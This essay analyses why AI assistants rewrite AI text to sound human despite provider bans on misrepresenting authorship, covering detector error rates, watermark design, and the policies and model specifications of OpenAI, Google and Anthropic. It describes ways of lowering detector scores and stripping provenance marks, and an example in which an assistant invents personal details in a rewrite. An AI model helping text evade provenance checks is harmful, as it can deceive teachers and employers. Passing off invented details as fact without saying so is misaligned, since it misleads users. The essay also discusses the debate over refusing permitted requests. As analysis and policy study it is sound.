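# Why AI assistants help rewrite AI text although provider policies ban misrepresenting authorship

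## What a request to humanize AI text asks for

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to humanize AI-written text, that is, to rewrite it so that it reads as if a person wrote it. The assistants commonly do so, although their providers forbid users to pass off AI output as human work. Whether this help conflicts with the policy depends partly on what the user is asking for.

Suppose an assistant has produced this paragraph:

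> Volunteering at a community bicycle workshop is a truly transformative experience that offers far more than practical knowledge. It not only equips participants with valuable technical skills but also fosters a deep sense of connection, collaboration, and purpose. Moreover, every repaired bicycle stands as a testament to the crucial role that sustainability plays in today's rapidly changing world.

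The user answers, "make this sound more human", and the assistant offers a new version:

> I spend most Saturdays at a volunteer-run bike workshop. I can now true a wheel and change a brake cable, though the first few cables I fitted slipped. People hang around and talk while they wait. In March we got a bike going again after nine years in somebody's shed, which pleased me more than it probably should have.

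The rewrite uses plainer words and drops stock phrases like "stands as a testament to". Its rhythm is also less even, with sentences of 8 to 23 words where the original's have 18, 20 and 20. It adds details that seem to come from someone's experience, but the assistant made up the slipping cables and the nine years in the shed because the original gave it no such details to use. A careful assistant would ask for real details or leave a gap for them.

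The first paragraph only slightly exaggerates the habits of AI prose. To produce stereotyped AI prose for an experiment, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, prompted a model to open most sentences with connectives such as "Furthermore", turn verbs into noun phrases, prefer abstract wording and keep sentences between 22 and 30 words long. AI prose also differs measurably from human writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human writing with the output of eight language models on 14 countable features. A simple linear classifier told the two apart with over 90% accuracy in nearly every condition. It relied most consistently on lexical diversity (roughly, how seldom a text repeats its words) and entropy (how evenly a text spreads its use of them), and the AI texts scored higher on both.

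Machine text can have varied wording within a page and still seem formulaic, perhaps because a model draws on the same limited vocabulary from page to page. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports about 46,000 distinct words in eight million words of machine text, compared with about 123,000 in the same amount of human text.

This kind of rewriting can invent or alter details. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial "humanizers", which are sold to make AI text pass as human to detection software, on documents that included application essays, marketing copy and business e-mails. Every tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted span in 35–65% of the documents that contained one. Most of these changes were to quoted spans, many of which were only sample phrasings. Counting only numbers and names, ten of the 11 tools still altered something in at least a fifth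 of the documents. The ranking of the tools means little because each was tested on only 20 documents.

### The four requesters

Four people could plausibly send the bicycle paragraph with the same five-word request.

A job applicant writing in a second language gives an assistant notes about their real volunteer work at a workshop and gets back fluent but generic English. This is a common complaint. In a randomized trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model for an essay said the result was less creative and not in their own voice.

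A marketer works for a bicycle shop that sponsors the workshop, and wants the newsletter to keep the shop's usual voice.

A student wrote her own essay about volunteering, and a detector flagged it as AI-written. Her situation is realistic. KJZZ's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how several detectors flagged a writing sample by Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, although she had written it all herself. McGraw now avoids certain words and leaves out commas she would once have used. In To Vima's *Students Are Humanizing Their Writing by Putting It Through AI*, Miles Pulvers, a university student in Boston, says he never uses AI to write essays, but runs each one through a detector and rewrites whatever it flags.

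The fourth requester is a student who had the assistant write an essay for a course that bans AI and intends to hand it in as unaided work. In the same To Vima article, history teacher Leticia Villaseñor describes pupils who do this by generating the essay and then using detectors to humanize it.

A useful answer is nearly the same for all four. The marketer would want "we" instead of "I", and the applicant would replace the invented Saturday with a real one, but all of them need plainer words, less regular sentences and some specific details. They differ in what they will do with the text. Misrepresenting authorship means stating or implying that a person wrote what AI wrote, when the reader would mind the difference. Only the student under the ban clearly plans to do that. It is debatable whether a recruiter or a newsletter reader would mind, and the applicant and the marketer may not have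 thought about it.

The flagged student wrote every sentence of her essay, but if she accepts the assistant's version, some of the sentences will no longer be hers. Her text would still differ from the other student's, perhaps measurably. When Shan and colleagues had models edit human writing, the results did not carry the footprint of AI-generated text, and the classifier's features were much worse at distinguishing them from unedited human prose. But a teacher who bans AI altogether might not care about the difference.

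### Style, detector scores and marks of origin

"Make this sound more human" can mean at least three things: improve the style, lower a detector's score, or remove a watermark or label. People often don't distinguish between them, and neither do the tools. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that tells the model to avoid 24 patterns Wikipedia editors had listed as signs of chatbot writing. The editors had made the list to help people spot AI text, as Slashdot noted in the headline *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI*. The plugin is described in *Humanizer* as a way to "remove signs of AI-generated writing" and make text "sound more natural". An editor might give much of the same advice just to improve the style, since it covers inflated symbolism, vague attributions and filler phrases.

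Lowering a detector's score is a different aim. An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a text was machine-written. Many detectors measure how predictable the passage is to a language model; others are classifiers that their makers have trained on labelled examples. Either way the detector produces a score *s*, and whoever uses it needs a threshold *τ* at or above which a text counts as AI-written. Two kinds of error follow, which Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define as probabilities:

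- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a human wrote the text)
- false negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given that AI wrote it)

A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI-written, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it labels as human. Raising the threshold for labeling text as AI-written reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university that screens 10,000 human-written essays will wrongly flag about 50 of them.

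Error rates vary widely between detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested four on 1,992 human passages and matching AI text. Pangram, the best of the commercial tools, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre, while an older open-source classifier flagged between 31% and 78%. These figures make the tools look slightly more accurate than they are, because the thresholds were set using the same passages, though Pangram also performed well at thresholds fixed in advance.

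OpenAI is much more skeptical of detectors. Its *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says they do not work "in our experience". It reports that a detector the company tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and that there were signs it affected second-language writers more. These results from OpenAI's own attempt do not show that today's best commercial tools fail in the same way. Even a detector with a low error rate has another limitation, since according to Brown University's *AI Detection and Limitations*, a detector may indicate that AI was involved but cannot determine how the writer used it.

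An edit can lower a text's AI-detection score without improving the prose, and vice versa. Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a school essay on a Kurt Vonnegut story that a checker rated "18% AI-written". The student replaced the word "devoid" with "without" and the score fell to zero, but the essay was no better. McGraw's missing commas make the prose worse by her own standards.

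In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of wedding vows, apologies and other personal texts until the drafts sounded like them. The editing moved the style towards each writer's own and away from the model's, but by the study's measure the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. Participants were mostly content anyway, and rated the edited drafts as no less representative of their style than their unaided writing.

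A watermark is a statistical or hidden mark that the provider places in output so that someone can check its origin later. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the vocabulary as "favoured" at each step, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. Unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, give or take seven, so a text with 140 almost certainly carries the mark. A label is a cruder method. It is a visible notice, or a field in the file's data, recording that AI produced the text.

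A request to remove a statistical watermark is harder to explain as a wish for better writing, because readers cannot see the watermark and removing it does not improve a sentence. It does remove evidence of where the text came from, including whether and how far AI produced it. A request for a lower detector score is more ambiguous, since a wrongly flagged student has as much reason to make it as a student who is cheating. A request for better style reveals almost nothing about the user's plans.

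### Rules for users and rules for models

Providers publish two relevant kinds of document. A usage policy sets out what users may do with the provider's products, and the provider enforces it against accounts, for instance by suspending them. A model specification describes how the models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the Spec, which describes the model, from the usage policies, which cover how people should use ChatGPT and the API.

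In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Neither document is a record of what the models do. When OpenAI reorganized its Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A user can therefore break the usage policy while the model follows its specification.

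The policy forbids false claims about who wrote a text, but a user who asks an assistant to humanize text would make any such claim later, to somebody else. A student barred from using AI misrepresents authorship when handing in the essay, perhaps days after the chat. The model receives only a paragraph and a request to rewrite it. In explaining why it writes detailed rules, OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

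The assistant also can't reliably tell who wrote a paragraph it is given. OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT's answers to "did you write this?" are random and have no basis in fact. Specialized models can do better. Wang and colleagues tested whether Jev, a model built to choose between stated options, could identify authorship in prose from US federal agencies. Given a random human passage and a random humanized one, Jev rated the humanized one as more likely to be AI about 86% of the time. But it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. An assistant that acted on such judgements would turn away many people in the flagged student's position.

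There are three main positions on what the assistant should do. The most permissive is that it should always rewrite the text and leave it to the user to disclose the use of AI to readers. Under an intent-based rule, it should help unless the user states or reveals an intent to deceive. Under an output-based rule, it should refuse to produce certain things, such as text with its watermark removed, whatever the user's purpose.

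## What provider policies prohibit and what the models do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict passing off AI text as human work, but none of them explicitly bans rewriting it. They forbid certain uses of the text, such as claiming that a person wrote it or handing it in without permission. Their wording differs enough that the humanized bicycle paragraph could break one company's rules but not another's.

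### The clauses in force

OpenAI has the broadest rule. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, users may not "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". A user breaches this rule only by stating that a human wrote the output, or by doing something that amounts to saying so. Telling a teacher "I wrote this myself" clearly counts. Putting one's name on an essay may also count if the reader will take the name as a claim of unaided work, but OpenAI does not define "represent".

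Taken literally, the clause covers even someone who jokingly takes credit for a limerick ChatGPT wrote, because it does not require an intent to deceive or a reader who would mind. But OpenAI introduces its list of banned acts as examples of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", so a user could argue that the clause doesn't cover a harmless fib.

"Output" is also a broad term, covering whatever the service returns in response to the user's input. If a student pastes in her own essay and gets it back with smoother sentences, the new version is Output even though she wrote most of it. But the clause treats a text as either human-generated or not, and gives no guidance on mixed work. OpenAI assigns its rights in Output to the user, so the student owns the edited essay, but she may still breach the terms by saying that a person generated it.

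These terms cover ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for individuals. Businesses have separate terms, as do residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the same clause.

OpenAI bans academic dishonesty in another document, its *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026. The policies forbid using the services to deceive people or interfere with their education, "including any use for" academic dishonesty or "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI does not define academic dishonesty, so in practice a school's own rules presumably decide what counts.

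The clause on academic dishonesty can apply earlier than the one on human-generated text, because it covers the use of the service and not just a later claim about who wrote the text. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT to humanize an essay so that she can hand it in as unaided work. Her purpose arguably makes the request a breach, even if she never submits the essay. The same rewrite for a personal blog would be fine.

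Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) forbids users to disguise the origin of AI output by "claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". Because this requires both a claim and an intent to deceive, it doesn't cover a user who says nothing about authorship, or one who honestly believes that a light AI edit doesn't count. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The rules apply to anyone using generative AI in a Google product that refers to the policy.

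Google's general terms of service are stricter in that they bar misleading others into thinking a person made AI-generated content, which a user can do without making any claim about who made it.

The main relevant clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". The current text is dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. A user can breach this clause without making a false claim or intending to deceive. For example, a student breaches it if she forgets that her course requires her to acknowledge AI help.

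The rule's scope depends largely on the words "submit" and "proper". Submitting suggests a recipient who will assess or accept the work, such as a teacher, an editor or a recruiter. A shop doesn't obviously submit a newsletter to its customers. "Permission or attribution" seems to mean either is enough, so a student whose course allows AI need not credit it unless the course requires it. It is less clear whether a student whose course bans AI could comply by crediting Claude. She would be honest about authorship but would still break the course rules, and a teacher might not consider the attribution proper.

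Anthropic also bars misleading audiences about where content came from, but only when the user does it by impersonating someone or creating a fake persona or account. That doesn't cover a job applicant who writes under their own name. Anthropic prohibits hiding AI origin itself only in a narrower case, when users generate automated messages to voters or public officials at scale.

The policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including developers and the customers of other companies' products that run on Claude, so a business that built a commercial humanizer on Claude would have to follow it. Anthropic bars tools designed for deceptive campaigns, such as networks of fake accounts or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), but does not mention humanizers.

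### How the rules apply to the four requesters

The table shows how the main clauses apply to the four people who might send the bicycle paragraph, if each of them uses the assistant's rewrite.

| Requester | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language job applicant | Breach if the applicant states or implies that a person wrote the text | Breach if the applicant claims sole human authorship in order to deceive | Depends on whether the employer allows AI help or the applicant credits it |
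| Marketer | No breach unless the newsletter presents the text as human-written | No breach without a deceptive claim of sole human authorship | Probably none, unless the text appears under an invented person's name |
| Wrongly flagged student | Her original is fine; presenting the rewrite as human-written is a breach | Her original is fine; a deceptive claim that she alone wrote the rewrite is a breach | Her original is fine; submitting the rewrite needs permission or attribution |
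| Student whose course bans AI | Breach of both the authorship and academic dishonesty clauses | Breach if the student claims to have written it unaided | Breach on submission as unaided work |

For the applicant, the answer depends on the employer's rules and on what the covering letter says, and the assistant may know neither.

The flagged student wrote her own essay, so she breaks none of these rules if she keeps her text. She risks breaking them only if she accepts a rewrite to satisfy the detector. OpenAI's academic dishonesty clause is also harder to apply to her than to the other student, because she is trying to prove that she wrote work that is in fact hers. But if her course bans AI editing, using the rewrite could make her guilty of the offence for which she was wrongly flagged.

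Some provider rules protect students accused of using AI to write their work. Anthropic classes a recommendation about academic misconduct as high-risk. If a school uses Claude to help decide such a case, a qualified person must review the recommendation and someone must tell the student that AI was involved. OpenAI forbids individual users to rely on its models' output about a person to make educational decisions that could materially affect that person. A teacher who failed a student because ChatGPT claimed to have written the essay would probably breach OpenAI's terms. These rules would not apply to a detector that runs on neither company's models.

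Details invented in the rewrite can cause problems separate from authorship, and crediting the AI would not make them true. If the applicant leaves in the made-up Saturdays and slipping cables, the recruiter will read a false account of their experience. Anthropic bans misrepresenting professional credentials, though volunteering at a workshop may not count as one. The marketer has more to worry about, because printing "I spend most Saturdays at a volunteer-run bike workshop" above the name of a nonexistent volunteer would create a fake persona, which Anthropic specifically bans when it misleads people about where a message came from.

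Anthropic's ban on actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" is less obvious, but it may come closest to covering humanizing that is meant to beat a detector. If a recruitment site bans AI-written applications and screens for them, a user who humanizes a letter to get through is arguably circumventing both its terms and its guardrails. It's debatable whether a university's detector counts as a guardrail. Even on the strictest reading, the clause only forbids getting around another organization's rules, so it doesn't cover the same edit to a family newsletter.

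### How the wording has changed

Anthropic's earlier rules were closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective from 15 September 2023, forbade users to "impersonate a human by presenting results as human-generated" or to use results to convince people that they were communicating with a person. A separate rule banned plagiarism and other academic dishonesty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective from 6 June 2024, kept both rules.

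On a plain reading, the old wording would have prohibited the job applicant from presenting the letter as entirely their own work, even if the recruiter had no objection to AI. It could also be read more narrowly, because the word "impersonate" and the clause about who is communicating with whom suggest that Anthropic was at least partly concerned with bots that pose as people.

Anthropic's current policy no longer has a general ban on presenting results as human-generated. A clause on impersonation, fake personas and fake accounts still bars convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they are not. A rule on submitting AI-assisted work has replaced the one on academic dishonesty. Anthropic also revised the policy in September 2025, as announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025), so these changes may be older than the current text.

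The result is more lenient towards the applicant if the employer permits AI, but stricter in other ways. "AI-assisted" includes work that a person wrote and Claude only edited, and the rule applies outside schools too. A freelance writer whose editor bans AI could breach it without claiming to have worked alone.

Google's older policy concerned claims that a human had created the content, and the newer version added the word "solely". This covers mixed texts more clearly. A user who had heavily edited an AI draft could have defended the claim that a human created it as partly true, but the claim that a human *solely* created it is plainly false. However, a violation now requires a more specific false claim, and a user who says only "I worked hard on this" has not claimed sole authorship.

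OpenAI made a larger change of approach, according to its changelog. In February 2021, when most people could use its language models only through applications that developers built, the company clarified that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed, which restricted what an application could produce. OpenAI moved to what it called an "outcomes-based approach" in October 2022 and introduced one set of policies for all its products in October 2025.

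A saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that the October 2025 text already prohibited academic dishonesty. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the latest changes, which cover training other models, young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access, but not authorship.

### What the model specifications cover

Usage policies apply to people, so they don't settle what a model should do with the five-word request. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. The chapters on helpfulness, honesty and avoiding harm contain no specific rule on humanizing text, cheating on coursework or ghostwriting. In the nearest example, a user wants help with the flow of an essay, and Anthropic advises Claude not to make radical changes to the content because the user probably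 doesn't want them. The example doesn't cover who will read the essay or whether that reader allows AI.

The honesty rules also leave the matter open. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, but this applies only to Claude's own sincere assertions. When a user requests a persuasive essay, both sides understand it as a performance. By the same reasoning, Claude is not lying when it writes "I spend most Saturdays at a volunteer-run bike workshop" for someone else to use. Anthropic says explicitly that the honesty principles do not determine whether Claude should help a user with a task involving deception, which instead depends on its rules on avoiding harm.

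Claude still has to be honest with the user. It should not give the user false impressions, and it should volunteer information they would want. If it makes up the nine years in the shed, it should tell the applicant, who might otherwise take the sentence for a harmless stylistic flourish and leave it in the letter.

Under its harm rules, Anthropic does not want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts, which can include essays, or to help people who are trying to deceive others. Taken alone, these rules could justify refusing the student under the ban. They are a weaker reason to refuse a request with no stated purpose, since the rewritten paragraph may never deceive anyone.

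Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh several factors before declining, including how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. Harm that someone else commits with Claude's help generally counts for less than harm Claude causes directly. Anthropic compares this to a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class being less culpable than one who breaks into a house.

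Claude usually can't check who is asking, so Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best single response to all of them. For "make this sound more human", the 1,000 would include people like each of the four requesters. Anthropic accepts that some tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the others is large. Claude should refuse other tasks even if only one requester in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous. Rewriting a paragraph about a bicycle workshop is much closer to the first kind of task, although a fraudulent essay can still be unfair to other students.

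Under Claude's constitution, a user's stated purpose can change whether Claude should help. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. The constitution does not apply this reasoning to schoolwork, and an essay is a far less serious case. Still, the reasoning suggests that Claude should be more reluctant to help a student who says that her course bans AI and that she will hand in the text as her own. If she lies about her purpose, part of the responsibility shifts to her.

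Anthropic also worries about Claude refusing too much. Claude should not assume bad intent without reason, lecture people who haven't asked for ethical advice, or deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. If it decides not to help with part of a task, it should say so. It also doesn't need to act as if it were the last safeguard against misuse. An applicant who asks for more natural English should therefore get a proper edit, without a warning about fraud.

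Whether Claude rewrites text by default can vary between products. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does, and Claude should generally follow restrictions that have a plausible legitimate reason. A university could offer students a version that comments on their drafts but does not rewrite them. A student whose request that version refused could still get a full rewrite from the ordinary Claude app.

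Anthropic sometimes gives Claude more specific guidelines than those in its public text, and it may use some of them mainly in training without publishing them widely. The lack of a public rule on humanizing AI text is therefore only weak evidence that Claude has had no guidance on it.

OpenAI added to its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the additions cover the use of context and memory, support for human choice, relevant social norms, side effects and human oversight. None of the additions it describes specifically concerns coursework, ghostwriting or humanized text.

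OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that a model's writing should suit the user's preferences, language and culture, which feedback and context show. This makes a request for plainer or less formulaic prose an ordinary matter of preference, but does not establish that a request to lower a detector's score is one too.

"Honest and transparent" is one of the Spec's five values. CNA summarizes it as being open about what the model knows and does not know, which mostly concerns the model's own statements. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundational value. Faithfulness includes understanding what users, developers and OpenAI want, so it doesn't mean carrying out every request literally. A user of a writing assistant may want a convincing essay, while OpenAI wants no academic dishonesty.

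Mowshowitz argues that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. A request to write malware for a bank robbery would be an easy case, but the bicycle request is hard because its innocent and dishonest versions can be identical. Mowshowitz also notes that the model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. That could help an applicant who hasn't noticed the invented details, but a student who has already decided to cheat will confirm the request.

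### What assistants do when asked

Few published tests measure how often assistants refuse to humanize text. The evidence that they help comes mostly from products and individual accounts. For example, Siqi Chen's plugin for Claude Code depends on the model following an instruction to avoid the signs of AI writing. Such evidence shows that assistants will humanize text in ordinary use, but it is not enough to calculate a refusal rate or compare companies fairly.

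Testing models with openly fraudulent requests would show whether they respond to a stated purpose, but it would reveal little about the more common case, in which the user gives no purpose. A model might refuse to write an essay for someone who says they plan to cheat, then rewrite the same essay to sound human in a new chat where no one mentions a school.

A better test would keep the paragraph constant and change only the request. One version would ask for a more human style without giving a reason. Others would add that the text is for a job application, that a detector has wrongly flagged it, or that the course bans AI. Still others would ask for a lower detector score or the removal of a watermark. Each prompt would need repeating because a model can respond differently to the same message. With 100 independent runs per prompt, the margin of error on a refusal rate would be at most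 about ten percentage points.

They would also have to separate refusals from partial help. An assistant might rewrite the text and suggest checking the course rules, ask for real details to replace invented ones, or improve the style but decline to help the text evade an AI detector. Counting all of these as compliance would hide the differences that matter most to the four requesters.

The results also would not show which requests the policies allow. Anthropic warns users that a block by its automatic safeguards does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. Getting a rewrite from Claude does not mean a student may submit it either, since the student still needs permission or proper attribution.

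## The case for rewriting and leaving disclosure to the user

The most permissive of the three positions is that an assistant should always humanize text when asked and leave it to the user to tell readers that AI was involved. Its supporters argue mainly that only the user can prevent authorship from being misrepresented, because only the user knows who will read the text and can tell them. They can accept that misrepresenting authorship is harmful. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully adopted this position, but both have published arguments that support much of it.

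### What the model can check

A user ordinarily misrepresents authorship only if AI wrote at least part of the text, the text reached a recipient, the user claimed or implied that a person wrote it, and the recipient's rules or expectations forbade that. Individual policies drop or add a condition. Anthropic's rule on submitted work, for example, applies even without a false claim.

| Fact | What the model has to go on when the request arrives |
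|---|---|
| AI wrote the text | Certain if the model wrote it earlier in the chat, a guess if the user pasted it in; the rewrite itself will be at least partly AI-written |
| The text reaches a recipient | Nothing, unless the user mentions one |
| The user claims or implies that a person wrote it | Nothing, because it hasn't happened yet |
| The recipient's rules or expectations forbid this | Nothing, unless the user supplies them |

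At most, the model has evidence that an assistant wrote the original paragraph. This does little to distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, because the applicant, the marketer and the student whose course bans AI all start with such a paragraph.

Even a much more intelligent model could not infer some of the missing facts, because they depend on decisions the user has not yet made. The student may decide not to submit the rewritten text and write her own essay instead. The applicant may not have decided where to apply, and one employer may welcome AI help that another forbids.

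Asking users about their intent would not help much. The assistant can't check the answer, and a student who is willing to deceive her teacher will presumably deceive a chatbot too, while an honest applicant has to explain themselves to get a paragraph edited. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lets the assistant ask questions to do a task better, but says it should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and gives no sign of wanting to build one. The approved answer gives the formula and a short safety note, and asking whether the user plans to build the bomb counts as a violation. If the assistant shouldn't ask about intent in that case, it would be odd to question someone who wants help with a newsletter.

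This argument depends on the model having little information about the user, and models are getting more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a user asks for a marketing plan and ChatGPT should reuse the names of three restaurants from earlier chats. A model with this kind of memory can also recall a syllabus that a student uploaded in September, including the line that bans AI.

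The examples that Clubic and Infobae report are about serving the user better or protecting someone's privacy. In none of them does the model refuse a request because of a memory. But if the model has access to the syllabus, people who favor leaving disclosure to the user can't defend the rewrite by saying that the model had no access to the rules.

### OpenAI's division of labour

The October 2025 Spec also divides responsibility for misuse between the model and the company. If a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the assistant should answer, even though a thief could ask the same question and use the methods. OpenAI calls the thief's use "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and leaves it to the usage policies, under which the company may act against the user's account. OpenAI used the same phrase in *Introducing the Model Spec*, its May 2024 announcement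 of the first draft.

Another passage is closer to humanized text. OpenAI notes that its usage policies prohibit some things, such as spamming and scamming, that the Spec does not always address specifically. These breaches are hard to deal with in the model because they are "about how content is used after it is generated", so OpenAI handles them mainly "at a system level", through measures such as monitoring, blocked requests and account penalties. Misrepresenting authorship fits this description almost exactly, although OpenAI does not list it there.

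A provider can detect some misuse that its model can't see in a single request. If one account humanizes 300 essays in a week, the pattern suggests an essay-writing business, even though each request looks ordinary. OpenAI can also investigate outside complaints. It states in its current usage policies that it monitors use and that people who break the rules may lose access.

But monitoring gives OpenAI no more information than the model has about what a student does with her essay. Her teacher may suspect she used AI but has no account to report. In practice, then, the school mostly has to deal with individual cheating itself. Supporters can accept this because the school made the rule and, unlike OpenAI, knows the student and can ask her to talk through her argument.

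OpenAI limits the principle. Under the October 2025 Spec, the assistant should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context. It is unclear whether breaking a course rule counts as illicit. The assistant should also refuse to help someone replicate a doctor's signature, even if they only want their insurance claim approved faster.

Copying a signature is an awkward example for the permissive position because the copy, like a rewritten paragraph, misleads only when the user uses it. The best reply is that a signature exists to certify who signed, so almost any use of a copy is deceptive, whereas a paragraph about bicycles doesn't indicate who wrote it until someone attaches a name or a declaration. This seems right for ordinary prose, but it is less convincing if the user also asks for the declaration, such as "I wrote this essay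 without AI".

The October 2026 revision probably keeps this division of labour, though this is an inference from two accounts that aren't specifically about these passages. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, with the same red lines and a fundamentally unchanged chain of command (the ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users). Infobae's summary of the changelog mentions no change to the treatment of misuse.

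Some of the new wording could support more caution. According to Newsroom America, minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms. What a student hands in affects the teacher, and a classroom ban on AI is one such norm. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it aims for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Humanizing text seems to be one of those situations, which makes the model's answer harder to predict from the published rules.

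### Text the user already has

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) had a broader rule that the assistant should never refuse to rework or analyse material supplied by the user. Its examples included translating, paraphrasing and summarizing. Humanizing is a kind of paraphrasing, so the rule appears to require the assistant to help with it.

OpenAI's rule supports this case less than it seems to, because OpenAI presented it as an exception to its restrictions on things like private information and explicit content, and had not yet used the draft in training. The rule also covered paraphrases only if they added no significant new information, so it would cover a version of the bicycle paragraph with plainer words and the same facts, but not the version that added the slipping cables and the nine years in a shed.

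By October 2025 the exception had narrowed to "limited requests" to transform restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, or sensitive content, such as erotica and gore. The assistant may translate a question about where to buy cannabis into German, or turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. It may not fill in missing parts of disallowed material or correct errors in dangerous instructions.

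This doesn't mean that OpenAI became less willing to let its models rewrite ordinary text, which was never banned and so never needed an exception. Under the general rule, the assistant should refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it, so a user who wants a newsletter to sound less stiff needs no special permission.

Two of OpenAI's reasons for the exception also apply to humanizing. One is that many other tools can do the same job, and companies already sell dedicated humanizers. The other is that such transformations have many legitimate uses, as humanizing does.

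The remaining reason, that transforming content a user already has adds little to their power to do harm, applies less well to rewriting AI text. A dangerous recipe is dangerous because of the information in it, so translating it for someone who can already read it adds little. But the cheating student needs an essay that doesn't read like a chatbot's, and the rewrite gives her one. Supporters of the permissive position therefore have to concede that the assistant contributes something, and argue that it is an ordinary improvement in style that other people want for good reasons.

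### One answer for everyone who asks

Anthropic's constitution for Claude supports a similar conclusion. Its strict honesty rules apply only to Claude's own sincere assertions. A paragraph that Claude drafts for someone else isn't one, so the rules don't forbid making AI text sound human. If they did, Claude would also have to refuse to write dialogue for a novel. Any objection therefore has to be about harm, which Claude weighs against the benefits of helping.

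Claude also has to weigh them for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The trade-off can be written down. Suppose a share *p* of the senders would use the rewrite to misrepresent authorship, and a refusal would stop a fraction *r* of them. Let *h* be the harm avoided each time a refusal stops someone, and *b* the benefit that each of the other senders loses. Refusing everyone is better than helping everyone only if

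*p* × *r* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of every 1,000 people who ask for a rewrite plan to deceive someone, and that refusing would stop a fifth of them, while the rest would use another tool or edit the text themselves. Refusing would then prevent 60 deceptions and turn away 700 people who had no such plan, so preventing one deception would have to be worth nearly 12 lost edits to justify it. If 800 planned to deceive, refusing would prevent 160 deceptions and turn away 200 other people, and preventing one deception would only have to be worth 1.25 lost edits.

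The formula doesn't automatically favour helping. If honest users can easily go elsewhere, they lose little by a refusal, so *b* is small. But dishonest users can go elsewhere too, which makes *r* small. The result depends largely on which group gives up more readily, and we can't tell that from the five-word request.

The case for rewriting also leaves out options between rewriting and refusing, such as improving the wording and asking for real details. The applicant, the marketer and the flagged student all have these details to give. The student whose course bans AI also gets a better essay, but she has to supply some experience or invent it herself.

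The harm she can do with it is limited. Other students may receive lower marks by comparison, and her teacher gets a false picture of her abilities.

This reasoning supports rewriting in response to the bare request, but not in every case, because different wording comes from different senders. People who write "make this sound more human" are a mixed group. Those who write "my course bans AI, so make sure my teacher can't tell" are mostly students planning to break a rule, so *p* is close to one. The same reasoning can therefore support helping the first group and refusing the second.

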